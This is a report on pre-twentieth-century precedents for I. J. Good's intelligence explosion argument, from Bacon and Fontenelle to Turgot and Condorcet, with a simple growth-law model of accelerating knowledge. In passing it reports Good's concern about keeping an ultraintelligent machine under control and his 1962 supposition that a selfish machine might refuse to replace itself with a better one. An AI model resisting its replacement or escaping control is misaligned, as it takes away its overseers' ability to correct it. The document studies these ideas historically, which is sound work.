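# Precedents for the intelligence explosion argument before the twentieth century

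## What the intelligence explosion argument says

According to the intelligence explosion argument, if people built a machine better than themselves at designing machines, it could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form and its name in 1965, and it has since become central to debates about the future of artificial intelligence. Parts of it are much older. From the seventeenth century on, writers described knowledge that speeds its own growth, human beings who improve their own faculties, and machines that multiply and may surpass their makers. At least one recent scholar has proposed that the argument's first author was the French mathematician Condorcet, who died in 1794. Whether this is right depends on exactly what Good argued.

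### Good's argument in steps

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put the whole argument into one paragraph. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
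4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. People therefore need make no further invention after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good defines his machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so anyone who grants that the machine could exist has already granted that it would design machines better than people do. The open questions are whether anyone can build it and whether step 4 follows from step 3.

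An intelligence explosion requires machines to improve on earlier designs more than once. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which is mainly a mathematical study of how such repeated improvement behaves, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that Good's paragraph leaves this requirement implicit (Ord 2026). Good comes closer to stating it elsewhere in his introduction, where he expects ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines and declines to guess what principles they will use.

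The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing reasoning in *The Singularity* (2010). In his reconstruction, a machine that designs better than people do can produce something more intelligent than the best machine people can produce. People produced the designing machine, so it can produce something more intelligent than itself, and by similar reasoning so can its successor. The argument assumes that more intelligence brings more skill at design, that intelligence is a single quantity by which one can compare a person with a machine, and that each machine does what it is capable of doing. Chalmers calls the exceptions to this last assumption "defeaters": disasters, disinclination and deliberate prevention.

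Even without defeaters, a chain of increasingly intelligent machines may have a limited total gain in intelligence. Suppose the first successor gains one unit of intelligence over its designer and each later successor gains half as much as the one before it. Every machine is then better than its designer, as the argument requires, but the total gain never reaches two units. Given its assumptions, Good's paragraph establishes that intelligence would increase from one machine to the next. It contains no argument about the size of the increases or the time between them, and most of the later dispute is about those.

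Chalmers ends his quotation just before the proviso in step 5, so his readers see the claim about the last invention without its condition. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge kept the proviso when he quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity*, along with Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. Good himself was hardly raising an alarm, since his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

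### Two earlier versions

Good had been working towards the paragraph for some years, and his earlier versions differ from it in many ways. In December 1958 he lectured at IBM on artificial brains, and the text appeared the following June. The argument in Good (1959), *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, needed only a machine that was "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, which people could then set to designing a better one. Good thought an "explosion" would clearly occur at that point. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would have to work. Whether this led to a utopia or the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

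In the lecture, Good also gave a reason to expect a sudden change. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a "critical size", and that the move from having no very good machine to having a great many would then take only a very short time. He valued attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers partly because they would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about danger from AI, dates the argument to this lecture. He lists as a near miss John von Neumann's 1949 remark that automata above a critical size might build ever more complex automata.

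Three years later, Good (1962) proposed a more gradual route in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, one with that of "the baby Newton and better". They would educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a far more economical and larger one. Good also considered that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one. In that case, its owners could let it improve itself, for instance by growing.

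In his 1962 essay, Good predicted an "explosive development in science" and explained in a note that by explosive he meant far faster than had ever occurred before in any science. By 1965 he was predicting an explosion of intelligence instead. Cleverer machines would presumably make discoveries faster, but science could also accelerate enormously without any change in the minds doing it. Most of the older writers were concerned with the growth of the sciences, so this difference matters for any claim that one of them anticipated Good.

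### Four elements

Good's paragraph combines four things that can occur separately. *Accumulation* means that knowledge grows because later generations keep what earlier ones found. *Feedback* means that this knowledge, or something made with its help, speeds up the discovery of new knowledge. *Self-improvement* means that whatever does the discovering or designing, whether a mind, a species or a machine, itself becomes better through the process. *Displacement* means that human beings fall behind what the process produces, or lose control of it.

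The elements of the argument can occur separately. A monastery that preserves every chronicle and adds one entry a year accumulates knowledge, but only at a constant rate. The telescope is an example of feedback, since knowledge of optics produced a tool that let astronomers discover far more than their predecessors, but it did not make them more intelligent. A power loom displaces weavers but does not design better looms. Good's 1962 essay describes self-improvement without machines. He wrote that if machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, the main hope of an explosive development would lie in specially bred men and women, though he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. Under selective breeding, humans would be both the designers and the thing designed, and the species as a whole would not be surpassed.

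The 1965 argument contains all four, though some more explicitly than others. Good takes accumulation for granted, since a machine that started from nothing each time could hardly improve on its predecessor. Feedback and self-improvement appear together, because each new machine designs the next. Displacement takes two forms, as humans fall behind in step 4 and may lose control in step 5. They could fall behind without losing control, since even a docile machine would outclass everyone.

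An older text may have only some of these elements. A writer who describes only accumulation and feedback leaves out the distinctive part of Good's argument, that the discoverer changes. Stories of machines taking over the earth include displacement but may not explain how knowledge grows.

### A law of growth

The elements distinguish kinds of process. To compare their speed it helps to have an equation, and a very simple one will do:

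dK/dt = aK^φ

Here K is the stock of knowledge, t is time, a is a positive constant and φ (phi) is an exponent. The left side is the rate at which the stock is growing, so the amount of new knowledge per year equals a constant times the present stock raised to the power φ. Ord uses the same law for the capability of AI systems, with different letters.

The exponent φ measures how much the existing stock of knowledge helps produce more. If φ is 0, the yearly addition is constant, as in the monastery. If φ is between 0 and 1, doubling the stock raises the yearly addition but less than doubles it. If φ is 1, the yearly addition also doubles, which gives exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. If φ is above 1, the yearly addition more than doubles and growth is hyperbolic, meaning each doubling takes less time than the one before and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If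 φ is below 0, existing knowledge makes new knowledge harder to produce, and the yearly addition shrinks as the stock grows.

Old discoveries supply methods and instruments for new ones, which raises φ. But people tend to make the easy discoveries first, which lowers it. The philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the remaining fish are deeper and warier. His *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) gives the example of the number of drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, which fell from over forty in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s.

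Self-improvement can change the exponent. In one family of models that Ord describes, a fixed number of researchers gives an exponent of 1 − β, where β is a positive number that measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. This exponent is always below 1. If the researchers are machines, and each gain in their efficiency amounts to having more of them, the exponent rises to 1 + λ − β, where λ, at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. Growth then becomes hyperbolic whenever λ is larger than β. The exponent is higher in the second case because the process enlarges its own workforce, while β stays the same.

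For example, if K starts at 1 and a = 0.1 a year, every version begins by adding 0.1 a year.

| | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K after t years | (1 + 0.05t)² | e^(0.1t) | 1/(1 − 0.1t) |
| K at year 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| K at year 9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| K at year 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | infinite |
| Years for the first three doublings | 8.3, 11.7, 16.6 | 6.9, 6.9, 6.9 | 5, 2.5, 1.25 |

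In the last column, K takes five years to double. It then reaches 10 at year nine, 100 about five weeks before year ten, and 1,000 less than four days before year ten. From the same start, K becomes infinite after 1/(a(φ − 1)) years, which is year 20 for φ = 1.5 and year 100 for φ = 1.1. If the exponent is only just above 1, the blow-up may therefore be too far off to matter.

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes that growth will become infinite. He treats the date at which a model predicts infinity as the point by which some neglected limit must have taken over. A hyperbola can still be the best description of growth over a long period before that date, even if hyperbolic growth ends early. Thorstad's example is world population, which grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model forecast that it would become infinite by 2026, but hyperbolic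 growth ended before then.

### Speeding up and running away

Progress *speeds up* when each year adds more than the year before. It *runs away* when the growth rate, the yearly addition as a share of the existing stock, keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the last.

The yearly addition rises in all three columns of the table. With φ = 0.5 it rises from 0.1 to about 0.145 by year nine, while the growth rate falls from 10 per cent to about 7. With φ = 1 the yearly addition rises to about 0.25 and the growth rate stays at 10 per cent. The growth rate rises only with φ = 2, from 10 per cent to 100 per cent at year nine.

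Thorstad also distinguishes absolute from relative growth, and shows why the distinction matters for exponential growth. Something that grows by 2 per cent a year adds more each year than the year before, but takes almost 350 years to become a thousand times larger. Some writers, including Chalmers, have modelled an intelligence explosion as exponential, so the boundary is partly a matter of choice. Current formal work tends to draw it where this report does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) requires a self-sustaining rise in the growth rate, which excludes both a temporary spurt and a rate that settles at a constant. It mentions reaching infinity at a finite date as an alternative definition, and the two coincide in its model. They do not coincide in a case Ord gives, dK/dt = K log K, where the doubling time shrinks for ever but the stock is finite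 at every date. Running away is therefore a slightly weaker condition than hyperbolic growth, though the two are equivalent under the power law above.

The pace of growth is separate from what is growing. The stock of books could in principle grow at a runaway pace without readers becoming more intelligent, and that would not be an intelligence explosion. Machines could also far surpass people through steady exponential improvement, or even slower improvement, if human abilities stayed the same.

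The distinction is hard to apply to a writer who saw only the beginning of a curve. At year three of the worked example, K is 1.32, 1.35 and 1.43 in the three cases, and no historical measure of knowledge is fine enough to tell those apart. Someone in 1700 or 1800 who reported that the sciences were advancing faster with every generation had evidence that progress was speeding up, but could not have had much evidence that it would run away. We have to judge whether he expected that from the mechanism he gave. The question is whether he thought a larger stock of knowledge only brings larger additions or also raises the rate of growth itself.

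## Knowledge that builds on itself, from Bacon to Turgot

Before the seventeenth century hardly anyone in Europe argued that knowledge would keep growing. The historian J. B. Bury, in *The Idea of Progress* (1920), attributes this partly to the ancient belief that the world runs in cycles. In Plato's version a cycle lasts 72,000 years. A god controls the world for the first half, it decays in the second, and then everything starts again. The emperor Marcus Aurelius concluded that a man of forty with moderate intelligence had already seen everything that would ever happen. If the world runs in cycles, people may accumulate knowledge for a while, but they will lose it again. Even the Roman philosopher Seneca, who expected later generations to explain comets and to marvel at his own generation's ignorance, believed that fire and flood periodically destroyed human life.

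In 1577 the French classicist Louis Le Roy wrote that his own age, with its printing and mariner's compass, matched the greatest ages of the past and in some respects surpassed them. But every earlier civilisation had reached perfection and then decayed, so he reasoned that his own would too, and he imagined invaders burning the libraries of Europe. He disliked this conclusion and avoided it by supposing that Providence might make an exception.

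### Bacon's instruments for the mind

Francis Bacon, the English statesman and philosopher, considered the doctrine of cycles the greatest obstacle to science because it made people despair of advancing. His *Novum Organum* (1620) explained the long periods of stagnation without appealing to cycles. By his count, science had flourished in only three periods, the Greek, the Roman and his own, each lasting barely two centuries, and the best Greek and Roman minds had gone into morals and politics. He thought knowledge had stalled because people worked on the wrong subjects with the wrong methods, which they could correct.

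Bacon's correction was a method, which he thought of as a tool. Early in the book he remarks that neither the hand nor the understanding can do much without instruments. Later he compares his method to a ruler or a pair of compasses, with which an unpractised hand can draw a line or a circle about as well as a skilled one. Just as a ruler improves the drawing but not the hand, Bacon's method helps minds discover more without making the minds any better, so his scheme involves no self-improvement.

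The tool itself, however, can improve. Bacon ends the first book, in aphorism 130, by conceding that his rules are not perfect and adding that the art of making discoveries can grow along with the discoveries. This is feedback, since discoveries improve the way people make further discoveries. He devotes one sentence to it and gives no rate. In the growth law, this feedback raises the exponent φ, but we can't tell from his remark whether φ exceeds 1. Bacon may not have thought there was room for a long acceleration. Bury's impression was that Bacon expected a properly conducted inquiry to extract all of nature's secrets within a few generations, and Bacon believed he was living in the old age of the world.

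### One man who always learns

Bacon argued that the Greeks and Romans had lived in the world's youth, so his contemporaries were the true ancients and ought to know more, as an old man knows more than a young one. The mathematician Blaise Pascal developed the comparison in a fragment of a treatise on the vacuum. He wrote that we should regard the whole succession of human beings through the centuries as a single man who goes on living and learning.

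Pascal's image contains accumulation but none of the other three elements. He adds that the ancients reached a point from which the slightest effort takes us higher, so that we stand above them "with less trouble and less glory". This concerns how much we know, and does not imply that the man learns faster at a thousand than he did at a hundred. Someone who learned one new fact every day forever would fit the description, so the growth law with φ = 0 is enough to satisfy it.

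Pascal's fragment stayed unpublished until 1779, so Bury gives it no part in the development of the theory of progress. Pascal anticipated the eighteenth-century writers, but they did not learn the idea from him. They got the same comparison from other sources, including Fontenelle.

### The moderns and the summit

In the later seventeenth century, French and English writers fought a long literary quarrel over whether modern authors could equal the Greeks and Romans. Bernard de Fontenelle, who later became secretary of the French Academy of Sciences, sided with the moderns in a short *Digression* of January 1688. He reduced the dispute to whether trees were larger in antiquity. If they were, nature was more vigorous then and might also have produced better brains. If they were not, nature has always worked with the same material, and Plato's head was made of nothing finer than a modern philosopher's.

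Fontenelle inferred that all the differences between ages come from time and circumstances. He held that the ancients made the first inventions because they came first, and that they cleared the way for true theories by exhausting most of the false ones, such as the numbers of the Pythagoreans and the ideas of Plato. Later generations would surpass his own because they would have more experience and better methods of reasoning. He called the improvement of method a science in itself, the hardest and the least studied. He added that the process evidently has no end, so he revised the image of humanity as a single man, who has had an infancy and a youth but will have no old age.

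Fontenelle describes accumulation with some feedback, which comes through method. In a later work he added that each science can develop only after certain others have, so further discovery depends on existing knowledge. His case for the moderns excludes self-improvement because it requires human intelligence to stay the same. Bury observes that Fontenelle's principle excluded degeneration and "equally excluded evolution". Fontenelle says knowledge grows "without end" but doesn't say how fast, so his claim could fit any curve whose positive yearly additions never dwindle to nothing.

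The English essayist Sir William Temple attacked the premise in 1690. He argued that soil, weather and accident may combine to produce an oak that no other country or century ever equals, and asked why the same should not be true of genius. Bury makes the related criticism that Fontenelle needed to show natural conditions had stayed the same, but only assumed it.

His friend Charles Perrault, better known for his fairy tales, took the same side in the quarrel but, unlike him, expected knowledge to level off after its recent acceleration. In his *Comparison of the Ancients and the Moderns* (1688–1696), Perrault estimated that the last twenty or thirty years had brought more discoveries in natural science than the whole of learned antiquity. But he thought that the age of Louis XIV had "in some sort, arrived at the summit of perfection". He wrote that progress had been slowing for some years,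 as the days seem to stop lengthening near the solstice, and that his contemporaries probably had few things to envy posterity for. The growth law cannot produce the ceiling that such a summit implies, because the total rises without limit even when φ is below 0.

The Abbé de Saint-Pierre, a friend of Fontenelle who wrote many proposals for reform, went to the opposite extreme in 1737. He thought that humanity was still in the infancy of its reason and would go on gaining wisdom for a hundred thousand years and more. He attributed the recent acceleration to sea trade, which had made more people rich enough to read and write, to colleges, which taught more mathematics and physics, and to academies, printing and books in the common languages, which spread and corrected new results. He predicted that if governments also founded academies for politics and ethics, a century would bring more progress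 than two thousand years at the existing rate.

That prediction amounts to a twentyfold increase in speed, but most of the increase comes from outside the process. Governments would found the academies once, and research would then move at a faster pace. In the growth law, this raises the constant a and leaves φ unchanged. Saint-Pierre comes closer to describing feedback with printing and the academies, because they are themselves products of knowledge, but he does not say that knowledge will keep producing such aids.

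### Turgot's common treasure

Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, later an important economist and for two years finance minister of France, was a 23-year-old theology student when he delivered *On the Successive Advances of the Human Mind* at the Sorbonne on 11 December 1750. The discourse begins by contrasting nature with history. Plants and animals reproduce themselves, and each generation replaces what was lost. Human generations differ from one another because language and writing turn the knowledge of individuals into a "common treasure", which each age inherits and enlarges. Turgot was explaining how humanity, which Pascal had compared to a single man who keeps learning, retains what it learns.

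Turgot's discourse therefore gives writing a special place, since it preserves the experience of every age for later generations to build on. He compares it to wings, on which the first peoples to have it left the others behind. Printing came late, although people had stamped letters on medals for two thousand years without thinking of pressing them on paper. He credits printing with putting the books of antiquity into everyone's hands and bringing to light the many facts, instruments and techniques that craftsmen had been collecting for centuries.

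This second effect gave Turgot an answer to the argument from the fall of Rome. A defender of cycles could object that if knowledge accumulates, Europe should not have known less in the tenth century than in the second. Perrault had replied that the sciences sometimes run underground, like rivers. Turgot explained how knowledge could keep growing. People always need cloth, tools and buildings, so the mechanical arts survive when learning collapses. Knowledge therefore grew in the workshops while the schools stagnated, and the Middle Ages produced paper, clocks, spectacles, windmills and the magnetic compass.

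Turgot also describes feedback far more concretely than anyone before him in this history. As mathematical truths accumulate, they allow more precise hypotheses about nature, which suggest new experiments, which in turn raise new problems for mathematics. A second loop runs through society. Farmers grow more food than they need, which frees other people to live in towns, practise trades and eventually study. The human mind then advances faster, carrying society with it, and gains "an increased energy" from society's advance. Turgot thought accidents could have the same effect, and his example is the telescope. A craftsman's son in Zeeland, playing with two lenses, extended the human senses, and soon afterwards Galileo discovered a new sky.

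Turgot did not think this happened everywhere. He wrote that some nations advance quickly, some stop at mediocrity, and others hardly begin. He attributed part of the difference to natural talent, but most of it to circumstances that develop talent or bury it. He also thought existing knowledge could slow the search for more. He argued that the regions enlightened first had not gone furthest, because people who revere their first discoveries try to confine the sciences within them. In his account, Egyptian priests turned philosophy into family property and religious dogma, and the emperors of China regulated study so carefully that they kept it mediocre. In a 1748 paper, he argued that Greece escaped this because it consisted of many small republics, and no single lawgiver could impose his views on all of them.

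In his *Notes on Universal History*, a plan from about 1751, Turgot took this point to the strange conclusion that violent passions drive progress. Had reason and justice ruled from the beginning, he argues, there would have been no conquests, peoples would have stayed apart, and everything would have settled into a fixed order. Bury calls the argument untenable because it supposes that early peoples were reasonable enough to renounce war but would have lost their reason as soon as they tried to meet peacefully. The objection is fair, but it leaves intact the more modest claim that ideas multiply when peoples mix.

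### Gold in a mine

In the *Notes*, Turgot also argues that more people means more great minds. He writes that genius runs through the human race as gold runs through a mine, and the more ore you take out, the more metal you collect. The more people you "draw forth", the more great men you will have, or men capable of becoming great. The English edition of 1895 explains "draw forth" as "educate", in brackets. Without that gloss, the sentence could refer either to the number of people alive or to the number reached by schools and books, and the argument works either way.

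The argument depends on a premise that Turgot set out in 1748. He thought that nature distributes geniuses about evenly across ages and countries, and that education and events decide which of them achieve anything. In his examples, if the dramatist Corneille had grown up ploughing in a village, or Racine among the Hurons of Canada, neither would have written his plays. If Columbus and Newton had died at fifteen, Europeans might have reached America two centuries later and might still not have known the true system of the world in Turgot's day. Bury reads Fontenelle as implying that someone else would have done Descartes's work if Descartes had not been born. Turgot agrees that a lost discoverer can have successors, but he thinks the delay could last centuries, so it matters a great deal how many potential discoverers get the chance to develop their talent.

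The same reasoning explains the medieval inventions, since a crowd of artisans is bound to include the occasional man of genius. Turgot also applied it to painting, arguing in 1748 that the English had no great painters because they had banished images from their churches, and so had no work for moderately good painters. French village churches kept many ordinary painters in business, and the great ones came from among them. Thomas Sprat had earlier come close to the general idea in his history of the Royal Society, published in the 1660s. He predicted a "double improvement" if science spread to peoples who did not yet have it, because the newcomers would add to the arts they received and begin searches of their own.

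Suppose that a fixed share of the people reached become discoverers, and that each makes discoveries at a fixed rate. The knowledge added each year is then proportional to the number of people reached. If that number never changes, knowledge grows by the same amount each year, without feedback. But Turgot believed that knowledge increases the number, through farming that supports more people with leisure and printing that brings them books. If the number grows in proportion to the stock of knowledge, φ in the growth law equals 1 and knowledge grows exponentially.

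He also believed that a larger stock of knowledge makes each inquirer more productive, as when mathematics and physics advance each other. This effect multiplies with the growth in the number of discoverers. Suppose that the number of discoverers grows as K^0.6 and the yearly output of each also grows as K^0.6. Neither effect alone would produce hyperbolic growth, but together they would, because they give φ = 1.2. Turgot never combined them in this way, and such growth would meet a limit because the supply of potential discoverers is finite. A society that gives one person in a hundred the chance to make discoveries can multiply its discoverers by a hundred, but after that their number can rise only as fast as the population.

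Turgot's process brings out more of the available talent and educates it better, but people's natural endowment stays the same in every century. When he remarks that humanity "perfects itself", he is describing how society emerges from its upheavals with wider peace, faster communication and better manners. His account thus includes accumulation and feedback, but not self-improvement. Displacement occurs only between nations, when one overtakes another, and never between human beings and something they have made.

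### Speeding up or running away?

Bury credits Turgot with a law of acceleration, under which every step a progressing people takes increases its rate of progress. This is the strongest claim anyone makes for Turgot as a forerunner of later growth theories. If "rate" means the amount added each year, the law requires only that φ be above 0. Knowledge would then accelerate, but runaway growth would not necessarily follow.

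Turgot's words in the discourse are looser. He says of the earliest civilisations that "progress leads to further progress" and "the inequality of nations increases". Whether widening inequality is a runaway process depends on how we measure the inequality. For example, two nations could follow the same growth law with a = 0.1 a year, with one starting with four times as much knowledge as the other.

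| After five years | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading nation (starts at 4) | 5.1 | 6.6 | 16 |
| Following nation (starts at 1) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Gap (starts at 3) | 3.5 | 4.9 | 14.2 |
| Ratio (starts at 4) | 3.2 | 4 | 9 |

The gap widens in all three cases, but the ratio rises only when φ is above 1. Turgot does not say which he has in mind. In the *Notes*, he argues that the world cannot be eternal, because in an eternity the inequality between civilised and uncivilised peoples would have disappeared. Someone who thought that leaders pull away at an ever-increasing pace is unlikely to have written this. He may have been assuming that conquest and trade spread knowledge between peoples, in which case the argument is little evidence about φ, but it gives no support to a runaway reading.

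However, the discourse also says that mathematical truths become daily more numerous "and hence more fruitful". If this means that a larger body of truths yields more results in total, it implies only that φ is positive. If it means that each truth yields more as the others multiply, it implies that φ is above 1. The second reading is possible, but one clause about one science is weak evidence for it.

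Turgot's remarks about his own time also count against it. The *Notes* end with printing, scientific journals and the transactions of academies, which have made physics so certain "that now only the details are doubtful". This is close to Perrault's idea of a summit. In the discourse, Turgot writes that humanity marches "always, although slowly" towards greater perfection, but he does not forecast its future speed. The acceleration he describes is nearly all in the past, and we can safely attribute to him at most the idea that knowledge speeds its own growth by an unspecified amount.

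### What Turgot added

Bury judges Turgot by his definition of progress, which requires a writer to expect the advance to continue indefinitely and by necessity. In his account, Fontenelle was the first to hold this idea about knowledge, Saint-Pierre extended it to society, and Turgot organised the whole of history around it, as Augustine had done with Providence. Turgot drew on general causes of the kind Montesquieu had proposed, and treated even errors and disasters as means of advance. Besides the law of acceleration, Bury finds in the *Notes* an early version of the three stages of thought, theological, metaphysical and scientific, that Auguste Comte made famous in the next century.

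The sociologist Robert Nisbet rated Turgot higher. In *Turgot and the Contexts of Progress* (1975), he argued that earlier writers had only sketched the idea of progress and applied it to arts and letters, while Turgot turned it into a natural law that covered the structure of society. He called Turgot's plan for a universal history the best eighteenth-century work on progress before Condorcet, Turgot's admirer and first biographer. Nisbet singled out Turgot's view that living peoples differ because they are at different stages of development, an approach that nineteenth-century anthropologists adopted. He also found the modern concept of culture in Turgot's "common treasure", which people pass on through symbols rather than biological inheritance. He does not list acceleration among Turgot's contributions.

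Bury has the stronger case on who first applied progress to society, because Saint-Pierre's book of 1737 does what Nisbet says nobody was doing. But Nisbet noticed a change in Turgot that matters more for the growth of knowledge. In his paper of 1748, Turgot treats creative achievement as rare and asks what conditions allow it, while in his writings of 1750 and 1751 he treats progress as a law. Nisbet guesses that Turgot had lost his Christian faith in between and replaced Providence with progress. The earlier paper explains more carefully how discoveries come about. In it, Turgot writes that chance leads to many discoveries and that "chances multiply with time", which is a reason to expect more discoveries but not a guarantee of them.

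The two historians also came to disagree about how old the idea of progress is. In 1975 Nisbet agreed with Bury that it dated from the late seventeenth century. Later, in *Confusion Over the Meanings of Progress*, part of a bibliographical essay, he called the belief that it is peculiarly modern a "widespread misconception", and in his *History of the Idea of Progress* he traced it back through the Middle Ages to Greece and Rome. He has a good case that the ancients thought knowledge accumulates, since Seneca plainly expected later ages to know more. But Seneca's reason was that hard problems take many generations of work, and he did not suggest that the work would speed up as answers accumulated.

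## Condorcet on science and teaching speeding each other up

The Marquis de Condorcet (1743–1794), Turgot's friend and biographer, expected the acceleration that Turgot had found in the past to continue. He was a mathematician who worked on integral calculus and probability, and his theorem about majority votes is still used in the study of elections. He was also secretary of the French Academy of Sciences and a leading politician in the early years of the Revolution. In a speech of February 1782, which *Progress and the Empirical Tradition in Condorcet* quotes at length, he declared that truth had won and the human race was saved. He said each century would add new knowledge to that of the last, and only the end of the universe would limit the advance. The speech describes only the accumulation of knowledge, but eleven years later he explained how knowledge would also speed its own growth.

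### A sketch written in hiding

By then Condorcet was a fugitive. In 1793 he attacked the constitution the Jacobins had hurriedly drafted, and on 8 July the Convention, the revolutionary parliament, ordered his arrest. *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment*, by the historian of science Lorraine Daston (2007), recounts what followed. A Madame Vernet hid him near the Luxembourg Gardens in Paris for nine months. The Convention sentenced him to death in October. On 25 March 1794 he left the house, convinced he was endangering her, and the authorities soon arrested him. Two days later he was dead in his cell. Accounts differ on whether the cause was a stroke or poison.

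During those nine months, with hardly any books to consult, he wrote the *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*. Lukes and Urbinati (2011), in their *Editors' Introduction* to his political writings, stress that he always called it a "prospectus" for a far larger history, of which only notes and fragments survive. His widow, Sophie de Grouchy, published the *Sketch* in 1795. According to Editora Unicamp's Brazilian edition, *Esboço de um quadro histórico*, the Convention that had condemned him then bought all 3,000 copies and ordered them distributed to French schools.

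The text has no definitive edition, according to the historian Keith Michael Baker, who translated the last chapter as Condorcet's *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* (2004). The printed version of 1795 contains passages that are missing from the surviving manuscript and that Condorcet presumably added before he died.

Condorcet's *Outlines of an Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind* (English translation, 1796) divides history into ten epochs. The first nine run from the earliest hunting bands to the founding of the French Republic, with breaks at events such as the invention of the alphabet and of printing, and the tenth is the future. In the introduction, Condorcet explains that he will give only results and that "the work itself" will supply the developments and proofs, but he never wrote that fuller work. The missing proofs matter most in the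 tenth epoch, where he several times writes "we might shew" or "we might prove" in place of an argument. He describes there in some detail how science and teaching speed each other up, but gives very little evidence of how strong the effect is.

### Room in the mind

Condorcet's argument that science and teaching speed each other up begins as a reply to an objection. In the 1796 version of the final chapter, *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, he remarks that nobody has ever thought the human mind could exhaust the facts of nature, since the relations of magnitude alone form a system too vast for it. But some people had imagined that progress would stop anyway, because a mind can hold only so much and the number and complexity of the things people already know must eventually absorb all their powers. Perrault had expected a summit because he thought little remained to discover, whereas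 on this view plenty would remain but nobody would have the capacity to find it.

Condorcet answers that knowledge becomes more compact as it grows. As facts multiply, people learn to class them and reduce them to more general facts. He gives an example, though for another purpose, in the eighth epoch of the *Sketch for an Historical Picture of the Advances of the Human Mind* (Jonathan Bennett's modern translation). He explains that Kepler's laws of planetary motion led to Newton's mechanical law and express its consequences. A student who has learned Newton's law can therefore derive Kepler's instead of memorizing them separately. With the same strength of mind and the same amount of attention, a person can then learn more.

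Better notation has a similar effect. Condorcet's example is the logarithm, which replaces the multiplication of two long numbers with the addition of two others found in a table. He observes that some calculations are so long and complicated that nobody has the time, or perhaps the intelligence, to carry them out. Without such shortcuts, the sciences that test a theory by comparing its numbers with observations could never have got past that limit. Logarithms therefore made some discoveries possible and saved effort on others.

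According to Condorcet, truths that once took the best minds enormous labour can later be proved by methods that an ordinary mind can follow. If those methods run out, and the remaining problems need more time or ability than scholars have, he expects simpler and more general methods to become available. In mechanics, we can increase force only by reducing speed, but he claims that new methods of discovery increase "both the force and the rapidity" of the mind's operations.

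Suppose that problems get harder as people solve the easy ones, just as the fish in Thorstad's pond get harder to catch. If new methods added only force, researchers could keep solving harder problems at the same pace, so knowledge would grow by the same amount each year and φ in the growth law would be 0. Condorcet says that the pace rises too, which requires φ to be above 0.

Condorcet expects new methods to arrive in time because the overwhelming number of facts that makes them necessary is also the material from which someone can extract a general law. This is a good argument that some compression will occur, but it does not establish that compression will always keep up, and the sciences may differ greatly in this respect. Newton's law compresses Kepler's without losing anything, whereas a classification usually discards information. Daston notes that Condorcet admired Linnaeus's system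 of plants but recognised that it deliberately left out much of what botanists had observed, in order to define each species by a few characteristics.

Bacon had already said, in one sentence, that the art of discovery grows with discoveries. Condorcet credits him with revealing the true method of studying nature, but adds that Bacon gave no examples and that his method did not change the course of the sciences. In Condorcet's account, the sciences produce useful methods as they advance, so each gain in knowledge can contribute to the next.

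### Newton and the school leaver

A discovery can also speed up research by improving the training of later researchers. Condorcet writes that the progress of the sciences secures the progress of teaching, which in turn accelerates the sciences. He ranks this "reciprocal influence, the action of which is incessantly increased", among the most powerful causes of human improvement. Research produces simpler proofs, so teachers can fit more truths into the same lessons. Pupils then begin their own research knowing more than their teachers did at the same age.

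Condorcet writes that a young man leaving school in the 1790s may know more of the principles of mathematics than Newton learned by deep study or discovered by genius. The young man can also calculate with an ease unknown in Newton's time. Condorcet thinks the same holds, with some restrictions, for all the sciences.

This is plausible as a statement about principles. By Condorcet's time, mathematicians had gone well beyond the results of Newton, who died in 1727. In his notes to an edition of Voltaire, which *Progress and the Empirical Tradition in Condorcet* summarises, Condorcet credits d'Alembert with advancing the mathematics of fluids and solving a problem Newton had left, the slow shift of the equinoxes. A good student could learn in a few years what had taken several outstanding mathematicians their whole careers to work out. Condorcet does not suggest that the student is as clever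 as Newton, or could have found any of it alone. Pascal had made the same point about the moderns and the ancients.

The example also proves less than Condorcet needs. It shows that people can learn a result much faster than others discovered it, which has probably been true as long as there have been teachers. For the loop to work, the speed of learning must increase. Condorcet asserts that what a person can learn in a given time, with the same intellect and attention, "will necessarily increase" from one generation to the next. Evidence for this would be a comparison of pupils of the same age in different periods, such as good mathematics students in 1693 and 1793. He doesn't offer one, although the later students plausibly knew more.

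In all of this, Condorcet assumes that people are born with the same abilities in every century. He writes that the stock of truths can keep growing even if human faculties gain no new force, and at the end of the discussion he notes that he has so far considered human beings "as possessing only the same natural faculties". He then asks whether those faculties might also improve.

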